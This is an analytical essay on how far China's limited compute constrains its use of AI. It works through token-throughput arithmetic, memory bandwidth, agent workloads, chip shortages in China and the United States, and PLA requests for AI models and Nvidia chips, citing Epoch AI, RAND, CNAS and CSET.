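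These efforts have had some success. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among OpenRouter's nine most-used models in the week to 22 November, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Combined token use of these three grew by almost 30% in a week, but the other six, all Chinese, still processed about six times as many tokens.

The United States has more than enough compute to train the world's best open models, but its leading laboratories have little commercial reason to publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else can run, and publishing the weights would let every rival, including Chinese ones, run them too. Nvidia, by contrast, profits from any free model that people want to use, whether American or Chinese, because it helps sell chips.

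## How much AI a country can run

Open weights let Chinese companies reach foreign customers through other firms' chips, but wide use of AI within China depends on the compute that Chinese firms can get themselves. They have enough to give almost everyone in the country a chatbot, but not nearly enough to give 100 million office workers AI agents that run all day.

### Heim's case for total compute

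In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025), Lennart Heim expected China to match American models that year. He thought this would matter less than people feared, because the United States would still have far more compute in total.

Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one factory can make as good a flagship product as a rival with ten, but it can't make as many, each one costs more, and it has no spare production line for trying out new products. Similarly, a country with less compute can train an excellent model, because any one model takes only a fraction of the total. But it can't support as many frontier developers, train as many models at once or serve as many users. It also has less to offer other countries in AI services or chips.

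Heim compares AI systems to remote colleagues. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. Their work raises productivity, and the advantage compounds. Heim supports export controls mainly because they limit China's total compute. He doesn't expect them to stop China from matching a particular American model.

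Heim describes a tenfold gap in compute between the United States and China, but the chart in his essay gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Later estimates of 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 are closer to the gap he describes.

His forecast about models was wrong on the best general measure. An Alibaba model came within two points of the leading American model on Epoch's index in July 2025, but the gap had grown to seven points by December. The forecast looks better on easier measures, such as user votes, which put the two countries almost level in March 2026.

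Correcting this mistake strengthens part of Heim's argument. If Chinese models are weaker as well as fewer, the United States has better AI workers and more of them. But the mistake also suggests that he was too quick to assume that a lead in models soon disappears.

### From compute to tokens

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, every active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters and therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token, plus some for attention. For a whole country,

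tokens per second = (compute × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Suppose one country has 5 million H100s, which together can do 10²² operations a second, and runs a model with 200 billion active parameters. Each token takes 400 billion operations, so at full utilisation the country produces 25 billion tokens a second. A second country has 500,000 H100s and runs a model with 20 billion active parameters. It has a tenth of the compute, but each token takes a tenth of the operations, so it also produces 25 billion tokens a second.

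This is the simplest case for substituting efficiency for compute, but its weakness is that the first country can run the small model too, and would then produce 250 billion tokens a second. The two countries produce equal numbers of tokens only if the first chooses to run a larger model, presumably because the larger model does better work.

### What memory changes

The speed at which a chip reads from memory often limits it more than the speed of its arithmetic. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes a little under a millisecond. Each read yields only one token if there is a single user,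 which leaves the processors mostly idle, but it yields 500 tokens if there are 500 users.

The chips must also read each user's cache of earlier text, so they write more slowly when the text is long. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could write with K2.6:

| Length of the input | Output tokens per second |
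|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The same chips generate 40 times fewer tokens with the longest input than with the shortest. A country with a fixed number of chips can therefore serve far more people asking short questions than companies running agents over large collections of documents or code.

Memory also changes the comparison between the two countries in the example. With many users, the chips must read nearly all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters on every pass, so reading time depends on total rather than active parameters. If the second country's model has a tenth of the active parameters but half of the total, it saves much less than the formula suggests. But Chinese developers are less far behind in memory bandwidth than in processing speed, which helps them most with this kind of work.

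Providers can also make each token cheaper but slower by serving more users in each pass. In the simplest model in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest, though the paper reports a much wider range in real systems. A company short of chips can therefore serve more people by giving each of them a slower service. In August 2026, Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second and typical foreign ones 113, according to the state research institute CAICT. The Chinese average for 2025 was 38. These figures appear in 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese finance site.

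### From tokens to finished work

Customers want finished jobs, and a weaker model may need more tokens for each one:

finished jobs per second = tokens per second × success rate ÷ tokens per attempt

Suppose the large model in the example uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and the small one uses 20,000, because it reasons for longer to compensate for being weaker. Suppose also that they succeed 78% and 44% of the time, the rates CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 on PortBench. With the same number of tokens, the first country then finishes 1.95 million jobs a second and the second 0.55 million, a 3.5-fold difference. The second country has still made up for much of its tenfold shortage of compute.

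The length of the job matters even more. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, one model gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 97%. Suppose the weaker model needs a tenth of the compute, and the user discovers a mistake only at the end and has to start again.

| Steps in the job | Large model succeeds | Small model succeeds | Small model's compute per success, relative to the large one's |
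|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 6 |

The small model is better value for jobs of up to about 113 steps, but it soon becomes very poor value beyond that. Engineers can raise this limit by checking the work along the way and repeating only the step that failed. Programmers can often do this with automatic tests, so a cheap model may cope with quite long coding jobs. It's harder in work such as legal advice, where nobody may notice a mistake for months.

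### Counting AI workers

Heim's "AI workers" are hard to count. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily output matched that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

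These workers can do only the tasks that the models can already do, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people. At the same rate, and with half of each country's compute running models, the United States would have had about 80 million digital workers at the end of 2025 and China about 15 million. Most of the uncertainty affects both estimates equally, so the ratio between them is much more certain than either estimate.

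Ten times as many AI agents may produce less than ten times the output. A company gives its first agents the most valuable jobs, and later ones may have to wait for data, customers or a person's approval. In Parrack's estimate, 3.5 times the compute made AI research only 1.9 times as fast.

### Light use and heavy use

At the end of 2025, China had about a third as much compute as the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's calculation. Assuming, generously, that its chips were equally efficient, China could have generated about 7 billion tokens a second with short inputs, or 2 billion with inputs of 25,000 tokens.

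China could produce far more tokens than chatbots need. If 800 million people each asked for ten 1,000-token answers a day, they would use about 93 million tokens a second on average, between 1% and 2% of that capacity.

Widespread, heavy use of agents could require more compute than China has. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If 100 million Chinese office workers had used AI that heavily during the same eight hours, they would have needed 3.5 billion tokens a second. All of China's chips could have supplied 2 billion, and the United States could have supplied about 11 billion. Both China's compute and the use of agents have grown since then.

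China can make up for a shortage of compute in uses that need only a short answer from a fairly good model, probably including translation, answering customer questions and simple document work. It can't do so in long agent jobs, where a weaker model fails more often and each attempt takes a lot of inference.

### Phones, cars and robots

Some inference can run on a phone instead of in a data centre. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If a phone's memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second, the phone can write up to 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. That is enough to summarise a message or translate a menu, but not to run an agent that has to keep a large set of files in memory, which would also drain the battery quickly.

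Running AI on phones would take many requests off data centres, but a smaller share of the tokens. Agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026, so moving all non-agent requests to phones would have removed only about a fifth of the tokens from data centres. That share would be larger for a consumer chatbot, since OpenRouter serves mostly developers.

The case for running models on the device is stronger for cars and robots. A self-driving car can't wait for a server's response before it brakes, and a robot must keep its balance when the connection drops. Each new car therefore adds little to data centres' inference load, although its maker still needs a data centre to train the driving model. A robot may also use a larger model in a data centre to plan an unfamiliar job.

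These devices need scarce parts too. High-bandwidth memory for AI takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, which has pushed up the price of both. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) cites analysts who expected this to shrink the world smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

### Shortages in China

China's shortage of computing power is easiest to see when a model becomes popular. Moonshot paused new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 because 48 hours of demand had brought it close to capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

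In November, users of DeepSeek's free chatbot began to hit daily limits, some after less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters. Users saw a notice that the servers were busy, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. DeepSeek has no paid version of the app, so heavy users couldn't pay to avoid the limits. China as a whole has plenty of compute for chat, but DeepSeek has only a small part of it, which it also needs for training models and serving paying developers.

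Other Chinese chips are idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between owners and customers. The industry ministry put utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Better software could put some of the idle chips to use, but an old chip with little memory will never run a model like K3 well.

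Demand is also growing faster than capacity. China's daily token use passed 500 trillion in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). CAICT says this was nearly four times as much as in the previous December. AI computing capacity, by the ministry's figure, grew 2.8-fold in a year, or about 1.7-fold in six months at a steady rate. By June, Chinese providers must therefore have been getting more than twice as many tokens from each unit of capacity as in December, or using a larger share of capacity for inference.

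The total of 500 trillion for China is hard to compare with other estimates. Epoch AI cites an estimate from a few months earlier of about 440 trillion a day for the whole world. China can't have been using more than the whole world, so the two counts probably cover different things, though rapid growth may explain part of the gap.

CAICT's standardised price for Chinese models also rose, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Typical foreign models cost about 118 yuan on the same scale. Scarce compute may be one reason for the increase, but *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes developers who want a better return after a long price war.

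Supply may get tighter. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, as Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*.

### Shortages in the United States

American companies also say they can't get enough chips. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened usage limits for subscribers at peak hours. CNAS quotes executives at OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft who all say demand exceeds what they can supply. They have an interest in telling investors this, but rental prices support the claim. In early 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years before, even though much faster chips had since come out.

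CNAS attributes the shortage to limited factory capacity. TSMC and the memory makers cut or held back investment in 2023 and 2024, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times its capacity.

CNAS concludes that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, since even the older H200 uses the same scarce factory capacity and memory as newer chips. CNAS favours tighter export controls, but it supports this conclusion with a good example. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its production capacity at TSMC to newer chips for American customers.

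Both countries are short of compute, but not necessarily to the same degree. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold, so even the company with the most chips may have to ration them. American developers do much of their rationing through price. If Claude cost as little as Kimi, Anthropic would presumably run out of compute much sooner than Moonshot did, relative to how much each company has.

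Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models if the shortage gets worse, leaving the largest models for work such as programming. That would help Chinese developers, who already sell good small models, but it would leave the highest-paying work to companies with more compute.

### What the Chinese military asks for

Military use is a good test, because armed forces will pay for the best equipment and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown's CSET, covers more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to track ships and submarines, recognise faces, make and detect deepfakes, defend networks and predict political unrest. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than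 200 miles.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were trials or prototypes, and they can't tell which ones led to working equipment. Their dataset also leaves out anything classified.

Later requests are for particular models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one unit that wants a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, and another that wants DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

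The PLA also asks for American chips. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. Another request was for a server with H20s, and a third was for time on a supercomputer that had to have V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. This is strong evidence against Jensen Huang's claim that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because it couldn't rely on them.

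But the number of chips needed can be tiny. At 10% utilisation, 16 H100s could generate about 23,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, enough for about 650 people at 35 tokens a second each. About 20 of Huawei's 910C chips match the 16-bit speed of those H100s, so the laboratory could probably have managed with Chinese chips if its software ran on them. Many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology. A Reuters review in Taipei Times (2025) found that organisations linked to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips, though Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders.

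Military systems in the field may need even less computing power. An enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its base, so the drone needs a small model on board. Controls on data-centre chips do little to stop drones from running such models. No realistic level of enforcement would keep batches of 16 chips out of China.

American compute matters more when models are being trained. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, and the PLA can use the published weights without buying Nvidia chips itself. McFaul and Bresnick therefore argue that slowing China's civilian laboratories also slows its military. This is their best argument for export controls, but controls would probably delay the military by some months, since they seem to add about that much to China's lag in models.

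The PLA would need large amounts of compute to run huge numbers of capable agents, for example to search foreign networks for weaknesses or to analyse everything its satellites and sensors collect. The requests show interest in both kinds of work, but not that the PLA has yet tried either on a scale that would strain China's supply of chips.
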